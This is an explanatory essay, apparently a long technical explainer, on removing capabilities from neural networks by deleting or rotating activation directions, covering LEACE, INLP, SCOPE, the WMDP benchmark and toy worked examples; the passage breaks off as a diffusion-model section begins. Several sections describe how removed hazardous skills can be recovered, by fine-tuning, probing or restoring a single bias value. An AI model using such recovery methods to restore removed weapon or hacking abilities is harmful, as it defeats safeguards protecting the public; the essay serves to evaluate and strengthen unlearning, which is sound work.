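# Rotating and deleting directions to remove capabilities from neural networks

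## What does it mean to remove a capability from a model?

A neural network learns its abilities from training data, and its developers may not want all of them. A large language model, which learns to predict text from much of the web, learns some virology and hacking along with grammar and history. Capability unlearning aims to remove one such ability from a trained model while leaving the others intact. Part of the demand comes from privacy laws such as the EU's data protection regulation, which lets people ask for the erasure of their personal data. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, lists such laws among the field's main drivers. Work on hazardous knowledge aims instead to keep a model from helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer.

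Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, define capability unlearning as changing a model to suppress one capability while preserving its unrelated functions. Suppressing a capability could mean removing the mechanism behind it or blocking that mechanism from affecting the output. Tests of the output alone cannot distinguish the two.

A model can score zero on a test of a skill without having lost the skill. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) trained a language model on one set of office-like procedures and then on another, after which the model scored zero on all 408 requests from the first set. When it was given the identifier of the procedure that each request called for, the same model completed 69.85% of the requests exactly, with no further training. The identifier contained none of the steps and none of the values to fill in. Qwen3-8B, an open language model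 that had never trained on the procedures, completed none of the requests with the same help. The forgetting in this experiment was a side effect of later training, not a deliberate attempt to remove the skill.

### Weights, activations and directions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, adds a fixed vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes this as x ↦ σ(Wx + b). The entries of W and b are the *weights*, which store what the model learned in training and then stay the same for every input. The layer's output for a given input is its *activation*, a temporary result that changes with the input. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, layers of this kind alternate with attention layers, which move information between positions in the text.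 All of these layers read from and write to a running activation vector called the residual stream.

An activation with n entries is a point in n-dimensional space. A *direction* is a vector of length one, and its dot product with the activation is a number that measures how far the activation extends along that direction. A *readout* is any later part of the network that uses such a number. The simplest readout is a dot product with a vector of weights.

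Levine's example is the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". If a layer's activation at the last word has a high component along some direction for plural subjects and a low one for singular subjects, that direction works as a *probe* for grammatical number. If adding some vector to the activation makes "are" more likely than "is" as the next word, that vector *steers* the model. A successful probe shows only that the activation contains the information, which may merely correlate with what the network uses. Steering shows that later layers respond to the change.

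The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts in general work like this. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a single activation that lies far along the directions for "peak", "pyramid" and perhaps even "Matterhorn" at once. The evidence for the hypothesis is good for many concepts but bad for some. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had learned the board game Othello from records of play. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes trained to tell "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99%. The information had been linear all along, but researchers had first looked for the wrong feature. Other concepts do not fit a single direction. For example, language models place the days of the week around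 a circle.

Not every feature is a direction, and the claim that some features are is too weak to test. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers make the claim about one named feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of inputs. The same advice makes sense for removing capabilities, because a method that edits directions can only be as good as the directions it edits.

A further complication is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated that very small networks can do this. Because the feature directions overlap, a readout along one also picks up its neighbours, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls interference. Levine draws five features in a plane, 72 degrees apart. When two adjacent features are active together, the readout for either is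 1.31 instead of 1.

### Facts, skills and tendencies

The word "capability" can refer to a fact, a skill or a tendency, which may be stored in different parts of the model. A fact is a single piece of information, such as which animal a certain kidney study used. A skill is a procedure the model can apply to new inputs, such as solving equations or writing Python. A tendency is a disposition to use or withhold those facts and skills. For example, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still have all the facts and skills it would need to do so.

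Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that these differences should decide the method. They tried to remove dangerous knowledge and, separately, the tendency to produce toxic text from four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A training objective designed for knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while one aimed at toxicity directions in several layers reduced it by 6–24%. They also cite earlier work on a common form of safety training, which found that the vectors promoting toxic text largely remained in the weights, and that small changes elsewhere had steered activations around them. In that case, training had changed the model's tendency to produce toxic text but left its ability to do so mostly intact.

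Information about the input is also easy to confuse with knowledge in the weights. If someone asks a model a question about virology, the model's activations will very likely encode the topic, because the words of the question reveal it. The answer is not in the question, so it has to come from the weights.

In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) use information about the input to block a skill. They found that queries using the same skill cluster tightly enough in the model's activation space to be enclosed in a box. Their method makes the model abstain when a query falls inside the box. For most of the skills they tried, performance on the unwanted skill fell by more than 80% in relative terms, and performance on everything else by less than 10%. The method involves no training, so the weights that perform the skill are unchanged. Conversely,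 a probe that still detects "this is virology" after removal has detected the topic, which is no evidence that the model can still produce the answer.

### Three approaches, and a benchmark

*Deletion* zeroes the component of an activation or weight matrix along chosen directions. It has no inverse, because activations that differed only along those directions become identical.

*Rotation* multiplies activations or weights by an orthogonal matrix, which turns vectors but keeps their lengths and the angles between them. It is meant to move the capability to directions that later layers do not use. The inverse rotation moves it back exactly.

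*Gradient-based unlearning* trains the model further with a loss that penalises the unwanted capability. The crudest version, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse on the unwanted text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a popular alternative, pushes the activations for that text towards a random vector. Some methods mix approaches. Das and Roy, for example, first project directions out of the weights and then train.

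Gradient-based methods need examples of what to remove and what to keep, and methods that edit directions usually need them too, to find the directions. The *forget set* contains material from the unwanted domain, and the *retain set* contains related material that the model should keep. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of enhanced pandemic pathogens for the forget set and general biology for the retain set. The usual training loss is L = L_forget + αL_retain, where α sets the weight given to preservation. Ren and colleagues define the ideal result as a model whose outputs match those of one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so most researchers use benchmarks instead.

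The standard benchmark for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released together with RMU in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on a different unlearning method, breaks these down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. The benchmark is a proxy because publishing questions about actual weapons would help people who want to build them. Its questions instead cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. For instance, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, and a question can ask about one of these. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score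 may still be unable to put the pieces together.

In a typical result, Das and Roy lowered Qwen3-8B's average WMDP score from 62.1% to 38.9% while keeping 95.8% of its performance on general benchmarks. The drop is large, but the score is still about 14 points above guessing.

I would not read much into small differences in such numbers. WMDP comes with a collection of texts to use as the forget set, but these texts may not cover what many of the questions test. *SHRED* (2026) searched them for keywords from each correct answer and found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences of wording. Results also depend on whether the model's answer is taken to be the most probable letter, A to D, or the answer whose full text is most probable. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*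 (2025), fine-tuning an unlearned model restored the original accuracy when answers were scored by letter, but not to a similar degree when they were scored by full text.

### Inversion, relearning and probing

A benchmark score describes behaviour. Three further tests look behind it.

*Inversion* means computing the original activations or weights from the edited ones. Whether this is possible is a mathematical question, with an exact answer for simple edits.

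A *relearning* test measures how much fine-tuning, meaning further training on a modest amount of data, restores the capability. A model can learn almost any subject given enough text, so this amount needs a comparison. The natural one is a *never-trained baseline*, a similar model that never saw the training signal for the capability. In the chess experiments of *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), these baselines needed 5 to 20 times more training text to acquire a skill than models that had once had it and lost it.

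*Probing* tests what the edited model's activations still encode. The tester trains a linear classifier on them to predict a label, such as the correct answer to a question, and compares its accuracy with chance. Accuracy above chance shows that the information is linearly decodable, but not that the rest of the network uses it, a distinction Lee and colleagues insist on. The classifier can also fail when the information is still present in a nonlinear form.

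### Who could undo a removal

How much these tests matter depends on who has access to the model. A user who only types prompts is limited to trying rewordings and adversarial strings. Blocking the output may be enough against that user if the block is robust.

A customer with fine-tuning access can also train the model on their own data through the provider's interface. The model could then relearn the removed capability, but the provider still holds the weights and can modify the fine-tuned model. For this situation, Li and colleagues proposed that the provider apply unlearning after fine-tuning and before serving the model.

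Anyone with open weights, which a developer has published for download, can do all of this and more. They can read every activation, train probes, undo an invertible edit, delete directions of their own choosing and fine-tune for as long as they can pay for computing. The developer cannot intervene afterwards or recall the copies, so what a removal leaves behind matters in practice. RMU's designers assumed an attacker without access to the weights, but Łucki and colleagues used that access to recover most of the supposedly removed capabilities.

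In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the weights. Filtering training data is a different technique from editing a trained network, but with either one, anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the ability back in.

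### A toy activation

A real activation has thousands of entries, and three are enough to show what deletion and rotation do. Take a layer whose activation is always

h = (s, c, 0).

The first coordinate, s, carries the unwanted skill, which we'll take to be spotting security holes in code. It is +1 when the code in the prompt has a hole and −1 when it does not. The second coordinate, c, can be any number and carries a feature worth keeping, such as how formal the reply should be. The third coordinate is zero for every input, and no later layer uses it.

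The skill's readout is the weight vector w = (1, 0, 0). Its dot product with the activation is

w · h = 1·s + 0·c + 0·0 = s,

so later layers receive the verdict on the code exactly, whatever c happens to be. With c = 0.7, for example, the activation (1, 0.7, 0) gives +1 and (−1, 0.7, 0) gives −1.

Removing a skill is easier in this toy example than in a real network. Each feature has its own axis, so there is no superposition or interference, and the skill's direction is already known. The example also leaves out the earlier layers, which compute s from the code in the prompt. The knowledge of what a security hole looks like is in those layers' weights, not in the three numbers in h.

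## What does deleting a direction remove?

Deleting a direction means subtracting from an activation whatever it has along that direction. If v is the direction, the part of an activation h that lies along it is (v · h)v, and subtracting that part gives

h − (v · h)v = (I − vvᵀ)h.

The matrix P = I − vvᵀ is a *projection*, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and vvᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢvⱼ. P sends v to zero and leaves vectors at right angles to v unchanged.

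In the toy activation h = (s, c, 0), the skill lies along v = (1, 0, 0). The matrix P then has 0, 1, 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so Ph = (0, c, 0). The skill's readout is zero for every prompt, while the formality feature c keeps its value. The activations for code with a security hole, (1, 0.7, 0), and code without one, (−1, 0.7, 0), both become (0, 0.7, 0), so no calculation on that vector can determine whether the code had a security hole.

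The same holds in n dimensions. The outputs of P fill only n − 1 of them (P has *rank* n − 1), so P maps infinitely many activations to each output and has no inverse. If the columns of a matrix Q are k unit vectors at right angles to one another, then I − QQᵀ deletes those k directions and has rank n − k.

P erases s from one activation, but the earlier layers will compute s again for the next prompt, so the projection's position in the model matters.

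### At run time or in the weights

A developer can apply P as an extra step between two layers while the model runs. This doesn't change the weights, so anyone who has the model's files can remove the step, and the model will use s as before.

The developer can also multiply P into a weight matrix. If the layer that produces h ends in a matrix multiplication, h = Az, then replacing A with PA makes the layer produce Ph directly. In the toy example, this sets the first row of A to zero, and the row's original values can't be recovered from PA. But z still contains the information that row used to compute s, so an attacker would only have to retrain that row.

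Replacing the next layer's matrix W with WP, instead of projecting h, gives the same output because (WP)h = W(Ph). But s stays in h, where a linear probe could recover it perfectly. In a transformer, many layers write to the same residual stream, so keeping a direction out of it requires projecting every matrix that writes there.

In *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning*, Pathak and Das (2026) tried both kinds of edit on image and speech classifiers. To make a model forget a class such as "airplane", they smoothed the activations of each airplane picture with those of its nearest neighbours, averaged the results, and projected out the direction of the average. They point out that doing this at run time only blocks the output, since the parameters still encode the class. So they also fine-tuned the last layers, with a penalty on the squared dot product between each airplane activation and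 the deleted direction. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, projection alone lowered accuracy on the forgotten class from 92.8% to 9.4%, and the full method lowered it to 0.2%.

A new linear probe on the fine-tuned model's features then scored about 10% on airplanes, compared with 95% before. Pathak and Das call the removal irreversible, but a failed linear probe doesn't establish that. The features could still encode airplanes nonlinearly, or further training could quickly restore the capability.

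### From INLP to LEACE

We knew the direction in the toy example, but in a real network we have to find it. An obvious way is to train a linear classifier to predict the label and use the direction of its weights. Deleting that one direction is rarely enough, because other directions also correlate with the label and a new classifier will use them. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore repeats the training and deletion, ideally until no new classifier does better than guessing.

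Deleting directions can remove a lot besides the concept. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used INLP to delete part of speech (18 categories, such as noun and verb) from BERT, an early language model whose activations have 768 entries. After 20 rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a linear classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category. The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), removed 17 dimensions.

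LEACE is more economical because it starts from an exact condition instead of a series of classifiers. Belrose and colleagues prove that the following three statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor reading the activations does better than a constant guess. This is *linear guardedness*.
- Every class has the same mean activation.
- Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

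"Better" here means a lower loss, for any convex loss function, such as the cross-entropy that classifiers usually minimise. Equal means are enough because a linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean, and with a convex loss, spread around that average cannot lower the expected loss. If all the classes have the same mean, the predictor can do no better than if it saw that mean for every input and so always made the same guess. The covariance condition is equivalent to the condition on the means, because the covariance between an activation entry and membership of a class is the class's probability times the difference between the entry's class mean and its overall mean.

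So a matrix P linearly erases a concept exactly when PΣ = 0, where Σ is the covariance matrix between activation and label. The toy example shows why this can differ from deleting the direction that the model reads. Suppose people ask about insecure code in more formal language, so that c = 0.5s + e, where e has mean zero and is unrelated to s. The two class means are now (1, 0.5, 0) and (−1, −0.5, 0). Deleting the first axis leaves them at (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5, 0), so a linear classifier can still use formality to guess at the security hole. LEACE would turn the activation into (0, c − 0.5s, 0), which keeps only the variation in formality that is unrelated to s. This removes some of the wanted feature, which is unavoidable because the two features are correlated in the data.

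### Orthogonal and oblique projections

Many matrices satisfy PΣ = 0. LEACE uses the one that moves the activations least, in mean squared distance. It first rescales the data so that the variance is equal in every direction, then projects out the directions that covary with the label, and then undoes the rescaling. The result is usually an *oblique* projection, which sends the same directions to zero as an orthogonal one, but its outputs need not be perpendicular to those directions.

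Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference with four points in a plane. The first coordinate is unrelated to the label, and the second is the first coordinate plus the label.

| Original point | Label | After orthogonal projection | After oblique projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

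The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the direction to delete is the vertical one. The orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero. It moves two of the points by a distance of 2 and leaves the others in place, for a mean squared distance of 2. The oblique projection replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first. This moves every point by 1, so the mean squared distance is 1. Both projections map each positive point onto a negative one, so the label can't be recovered from the result. The oblique projection changes the data less because it keeps the part of the second coordinate that the first one predicts.

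### What the linear guarantee leaves out

Two classes can have equal means and still be distinguishable. Suppose a feature takes the values −1 and +1 equally often in one class and is always 0 in the other. Both means are zero, so LEACE changes nothing, yet squaring the feature separates the classes perfectly. The later layers of a network are nonlinear and could separate the classes in a similar way.

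Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how much information of this kind real models contain. They erased three concepts (sycophancy, gender and the safety of a response) from the middle layers of 13 language models, then trained a small neural network to recover each concept. On average, the network did 18 to 19 points better than guessing the more common class after LEACE, and about 14 to 16 points better after INLP. The results varied widely between concepts. Linear methods were enough to remove sycophancy, while gender was the hardest to remove.

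The guarantee also concerns averages over the whole population. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's encodings of short biographies and used a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. A measure of the difference in the classifier's accuracy between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased encodings. Men and women had the same mean encoding overall after erasure, but their means could still differ within a profession, such as among nurses or surgeons.

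Deleting a direction at one layer can also leave copies of the information elsewhere. Attention may bring it in from other positions in the text, and a later layer may recompute it from what remains. In the toy example, a later layer could recompute s if the residual stream still contained the code from the prompt.

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time. The effect on word prediction was mild before layer 8 and largest at layer 11, although linear probes detect part of speech best in earlier layers. The researchers conclude that BERT mainly uses the information in layer 11. But later layers could also have repaired the earlier deletions, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

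*Concept scrubbing* erases a concept from a whole network by applying LEACE at every layer. It fits and applies the projections one layer at a time, from first to last, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones. Scrubbing part of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69, so the damage came from losing the concept and whatever overlaps with it. But part of speech is useful for predicting almost any sentence, so the experiment does not show how much scrubbing a narrow topic would raise the loss.

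### Erasing nonlinear traces

A stricter aim is to make the whole distribution of activations the same for every class, so that no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can separate the classes. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, train an orthogonal projection to do this. Their loss is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that, with their kernel, is zero only when the distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions the projection keeps.

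On BERT encodings of biographies, a nonlinear probe identified gender with 99.4% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for guessing. Keeping only 150 of the 768 dimensions reduced the probe's accuracy to 55.9%, but accuracy at predicting occupation also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. LEACE had removed a single dimension from similar encodings and lowered occupation accuracy by two points. A method that has to delete four-fifths of the dimensions is hard to call selective, although some of the extra loss may be unavoidable because gender and occupation are correlated.

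Avitan and colleagues get better results by shifting each activation separately instead of applying one projection to all inputs. Their method, MANCE, trains a small neural network to predict the concept and uses its gradient to find the shift that would most weaken the prediction. It keeps only the part of the shift that lies along directions in which nearby natural activations vary. It then moves the activation a short way and repeats, retraining the predictor every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a correction for the largest differences in covariance between the classes.

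In tests of MANCE++, accuracy on a related concept, such as profession when erasing gender, was allowed to fall by at most 3 points. MANCE++ stayed within this limit in 37 of 39 combinations of model and concept, where a new nonlinear probe predicted the erased concept no better than chance on average. A version that could move activations in any direction stayed within the limit in only 30, and the probe was still 9.8 points above chance. This is good evidence that much of the damage from earlier methods was avoidable.

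Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that MANCE does not guarantee erasure, because a different probe might recover more of the concept. MANCE looks up the natural neighbours of every activation it edits, so the edit can't be multiplied into the weights as a fixed matrix. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no general method can stop every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

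### When one projection is enough

In one idealised case, linear deletion removes everything that distinguishes the forgotten classes from one another. *SCOPE* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the activations of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape, so the classes differ only in their means. A fixed linear map then deletes the forgotten classes exactly when it sends the differences between their means to zero. For K forgotten classes, these differences span at most K − 1 dimensions. After the deletion, the clouds coincide, and even a nonlinear classifier cannot tell the forgotten classes apart. In real networks, the clouds differ in shape, so nonlinear traces survive.

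"Deleting" in this narrow sense does not prevent a classifier from recognising that an input belongs to one of the forgotten classes, and the condition is trivially met when there is only one such class. Cai and colleagues therefore run a separate test, in which they train a new linear classifier on all the classes.

Cai and colleagues calculate how much deletion changes the readout values of the classes that the model should keep. If retained activations spread equally in all directions, deleting a subspace changes the value of a retained class's readout w by an average squared amount equal to the squared length of the part of w inside that subspace. For example, deleting the first axis causes no change if w = (0, 1, 0), and an average squared change of 0.6² = 0.36 if w = (0.6, 0.8, 0). They prove that no fixed linear map that deletes the classes, oblique or orthogonal, can cause a smaller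 total squared change. The total is zero only when the deleted subspace is at right angles to every retained readout.

Real classifiers are far from that case. In five benchmarks of objects, faces and voices, the directions that separated the forgotten classes lay almost entirely inside the subspace that the retained readouts use. The formula predicted the measured damage with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00.

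SCOPE avoids most of the damage to retained classes by projecting selectively. It applies the projection strongly only when the original classifier scores some forgotten class higher than every retained one. In a test on forgetting ten speakers, a new linear classifier identified the retained speakers with 80.9% accuracy after a fixed projection and 92.4% after the selective one. It identified none of the forgotten speakers in either case. Selectivity alone was not enough to remove them. When Cai and colleagues deleted random directions instead, the classifier identified the forgotten speakers with 89.4% accuracy.

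SCOPE can select the right inputs only because the original network's weights are intact and it still recognises the forgotten speakers. That may be acceptable if the developer runs the model, but anyone with the weights could leave out the projection.

### Two features on one line

Overlap is most severe when two features lie along the same line. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies this case in a network small enough to trace completely. An encoder compresses 16 input numbers into 4, and a decoder reconstructs the 16. Each input number is a separate feature, absent nine times out of ten. The network has to use superposition because it has 16 features and only 4 dimensions. The researchers fixed the directions of two features, A and B, and tried to remove B while keeping A.

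Let u and v be the unit directions of A and B, with cosine u · v = ρ. Deleting v with the ordinary projection I − vvᵀ also shrinks A to √(1 − ρ²) of its length. At ρ = 0.9 this leaves 44% of A's length, and at ρ = 1 or −1 it leaves nothing.

An oblique map can keep A whole, at a price. We want Pu = u and Pv = 0. Write u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)t, where t is a unit vector at right angles to v. Applying P to both sides gives u = √(1 − ρ²)Pt, so Pt has length 1/√(1 − ρ²). Any map that separates the two features must therefore stretch some activations by at least this factor:

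‖P‖ ≥ 1/√(1 − ρ²).

The factor is 1.15 at ρ = 0.5, 2.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. The map P = u(u − ρv)ᵀ/(1 − ρ²) attains the bound. Noise along t grows by the same factor. When ρ is 1 or −1, no linear map works, because it would have to both keep and delete the same line.

This is compatible with the minimum damage that Cai and colleagues derived. The oblique map preserves activations along u, but it cannot preserve a retained readout on every activation, because it sends everything along v to zero. Stretching also causes problems in practice. When Belrose and colleagues scrubbed some models with LEACE, the activations at certain layers grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing in an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector.

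Samanta and colleagues then compared ways of removing B when A and B pointed in exactly opposite directions. The network can represent both because the two features seldom occur together and its output function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The table gives averages over 30 networks. Detection of B is the probability that a random input with B gets a higher B output than a random input without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

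| Edit | Detection of B | Mean squared error for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Delete B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Divide B's readout by 17 | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Train B's readout towards zero, encoder fixed | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Deleting the direction and applying LEACE both reduced detection of B to chance but more than doubled the error for A. Training the readout seems better on both columns. Each output has its own weights and the encoder stayed fixed, so this training didn't harm A, but it also left everything about B in the hidden activation.

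Dividing the readout by 17 makes B's output small without making B any harder to detect. This scaling minimises the loss that Samanta and colleagues used, which rewards reconstructing B but also penalises any B output. In practice, training went further and pushed most of the outputs to exactly zero.

### Bringing B back with one number

When B occurs alone with strength m, its score before ReLU is qm + b, where q depends on the weights and b is a fixed number called the bias. Suppression had made b so low that the score was usually negative, so ReLU returned zero. But in all 100 networks of a larger experiment, q was still positive, so a stronger B produced a higher score.

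Samanta and colleagues restored only the old value of the bias b. Detection rose from 0.505 to 0.815. With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the network found 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. Restoring B's output weights as well brought back the original detector exactly. The experiment used a saved copy of the old bias, which an outsider would not have, but raising b far enough would expose the same ordering of scores without that copy.

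Another attempted repair replaced ReLU with the absolute value. This raised B's output, but detection fell to 0.159, far below chance, because the output was now higher for inputs without B than for inputs with it. A larger output can easily be mistaken for recovery, so any claim to have recovered a capability should include tests on inputs where it should be absent.

How well detection recovers when the bias, a single number, is restored depends on the architecture. With an extra trainable layer before the output, restoring the bias raised detection only to 0.538, below the original 0.787. With GELU, a smoother output function, there was almost nothing to recover, because detection stayed at 0.851 even though suppression shrank B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007.

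### What changes when the encoder can learn

In the experiments so far, the encoder was fixed, which guaranteed that B would remain in the hidden activation. When Samanta and colleagues trained the encoder at the same rate as the decoder, the length of B's encoder vector fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501), and a linear probe's score on the hidden activation fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

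B's encoder vector shrank mainly because of training on the other 15 outputs with B present in the inputs, rather than because of the penalty on B's output. When the researchers started from suppressed networks and trained only the other 15 outputs, with no loss on B, the vector still shrank to 0.0025. When they repeated this with B absent from every input, it stayed at 0.2. Training on B's output alone left it at 0.176.

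B had been interfering with the other features. It was statistically independent of them, so it could not help to reconstruct them, and it took up space that they also used. For a simplified version of the network, Samanta and colleagues prove that the loss on the other outputs is

L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n)vᵀHv,

where v is now B's encoder vector, σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs, and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training shrinks the parts of v that disturb those outputs and leaves any part that they do not respond to. In the experiment, the error on the other outputs fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152 as B faded.

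Even then, some of B remained. A nonlinear probe built from decision trees scored 0.72, down from 0.93 before suppression, while linear probes were close to chance. Adding a little random noise to the hidden activation brought the tree probe down to chance as well, so the remaining trace was faint and easily disrupted.

The independence of B matters for applying this to language models, because hazardous virology is not independent of the general biology in a retain set. Knowing one helps to predict the other. Samanta and colleagues note that when features correlate, training on the retained ones can reward keeping part of the unwanted one. So training a language model on the retain set might preserve some of the knowledge the developer wants to remove.

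## What does rotating a representation change?

Rotating an activation means multiplying it by an *orthogonal* matrix, a square matrix Q whose transpose is also its inverse:

QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I.

Q preserves dot products, because (Qx) · (Qy) = xᵀQᵀQy = x · y. It also preserves lengths and angles, since they depend only on dot products. Reflections also satisfy the definition, but they have determinant −1, while proper rotations have determinant 1. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) and many other papers call both "rotations", and the difference rarely matters here.

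Unlike a projection, a rotation never makes two different activations identical, because multiplying by Qᵀ undoes it.

### What survives and what breaks

*Mutual information* measures how much an activation reduces uncertainty about a label. Since h and Qh can each be computed from the other, they have exactly the same mutual information with any label.

Rotation also leaves the information just as easy to read with a linear probe. If a probe gives an activation h the score w · h + b, a probe with weights Qw and the same bias gives the rotated activation Qh the same score, because (Qw) · (Qh) = w · h. Every probe on the original activations therefore has an equally accurate counterpart on the rotated ones. Rotation also preserves the distance between class means, so by the LEACE theorem it can't produce linear guardedness where there was none.

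A readout that keeps its old weights is in a different position. Its value on the rotated activation is

w · (Qh) = (Qᵀw) · h,

so it now measures the direction Qᵀw of the original activation instead of w. This mismatch is the only thing that changes the model's behaviour. If the developer also rotated every weight matrix that reads h, the output would stay the same.

Engineers use this fact to compress language models. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates the activations between layers and cancels the rotation in the next weight matrix, which makes the numbers easier to store in four bits without changing what the model computes. The rotation still cancels if the normalisation step between layers is RMSNorm, which divides an activation by a multiple of its length, because rotation doesn't change the length. LayerNorm, an older design, first subtracts the average of the entries. As *Output-aware Residual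 Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this treats the direction in which all entries are equal differently from the rest, so the weights need rewriting before an arbitrary rotation will cancel.

In numerical checks in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), rotating a representation and changing the weights to compensate left the model's outputs the same to about 14 decimal places. Rotating it without the compensating change made the model compute a different function.

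### Rotating the toy activation

The toy activation is h = (s, c, 0), where s is the verdict on the code, c is formality, and no later layer uses the third coordinate. Rotating it by an angle θ in the plane of the first and third coordinates gives

Qh = (s cos θ, c, s sin θ).

After a rotation by θ, the old readout w = (1, 0, 0) returns s cos θ, but a refitted probe with weights (cos θ, 0, sin θ) returns s at every angle.

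| Angle | Rotated activation | Old readout | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (s, c, 0) | s | s |
| 60° | (0.5s, c, 0.87s) | 0.5s | s |
| 90° | (0, c, s) | 0 | s |
| 120° | (−0.5s, c, 0.87s) | −0.5s | s |

At 60 degrees, the old readout has lost half its signal but still has the correct sign on every input. If later layers use only the sign, the model detects security holes as well as before. But if the readout also contained random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the rotation would raise the share of wrong signs from about 2% to 16%.

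At 90 degrees, the old readout is zero for every prompt, so a test of the output would not detect the skill. The verdict is still in the third coordinate, and a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) reads it perfectly. But deletion left (0, c, 0), from which no probe could recover s.

When the rotation exceeds 90 degrees, the old readout is wrong every time. Its answers are still fully informative, because reversing them would make them all correct, but a benchmark that only counts correct answers would make this look like excellent removal.

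### Why the destination has to be empty

Rotating a skill into a coordinate that another readout uses can change other behavior. Suppose we rotate by 90 degrees in the plane of the first and second coordinates instead of moving the skill to the third. The activation becomes (−c, s, 0). With c = 0.7, the skill's readout returns −0.7 whether or not the code is insecure, so it no longer detects insecure code. But the formality readout now returns s, so the model writes formally when the code is insecure and casually when it is not.

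A 90-degree rotation from direction v to direction u moves whatever lay along v to u, and whatever lay along u to −v. For this to work cleanly, no later layer can read u, or the skill will affect that layer's calculations. Activations also can't have a component along u before the rotation, or the skill's readout will pick up u's old contents in place of the skill. Projecting out v doesn't require an unused direction, because it removes the component along v instead of moving it.

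Superposition makes both conditions hard to meet, because a network that represents more features than it has dimensions is unlikely to have a direction that no component reads from or writes to. In practice, researchers therefore look for a rotation that moves the unwanted material far and everything else as little as possible.

### Orthogonal Concept Erasure

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to image generators. A diffusion model produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The user's prompt enters through cross-attention layers, where a key matrix W turns the embedding c of each word into a key Wc. The dot product between this key and a query computed from part of the unfinished picture determines how strongly the word affects that part.

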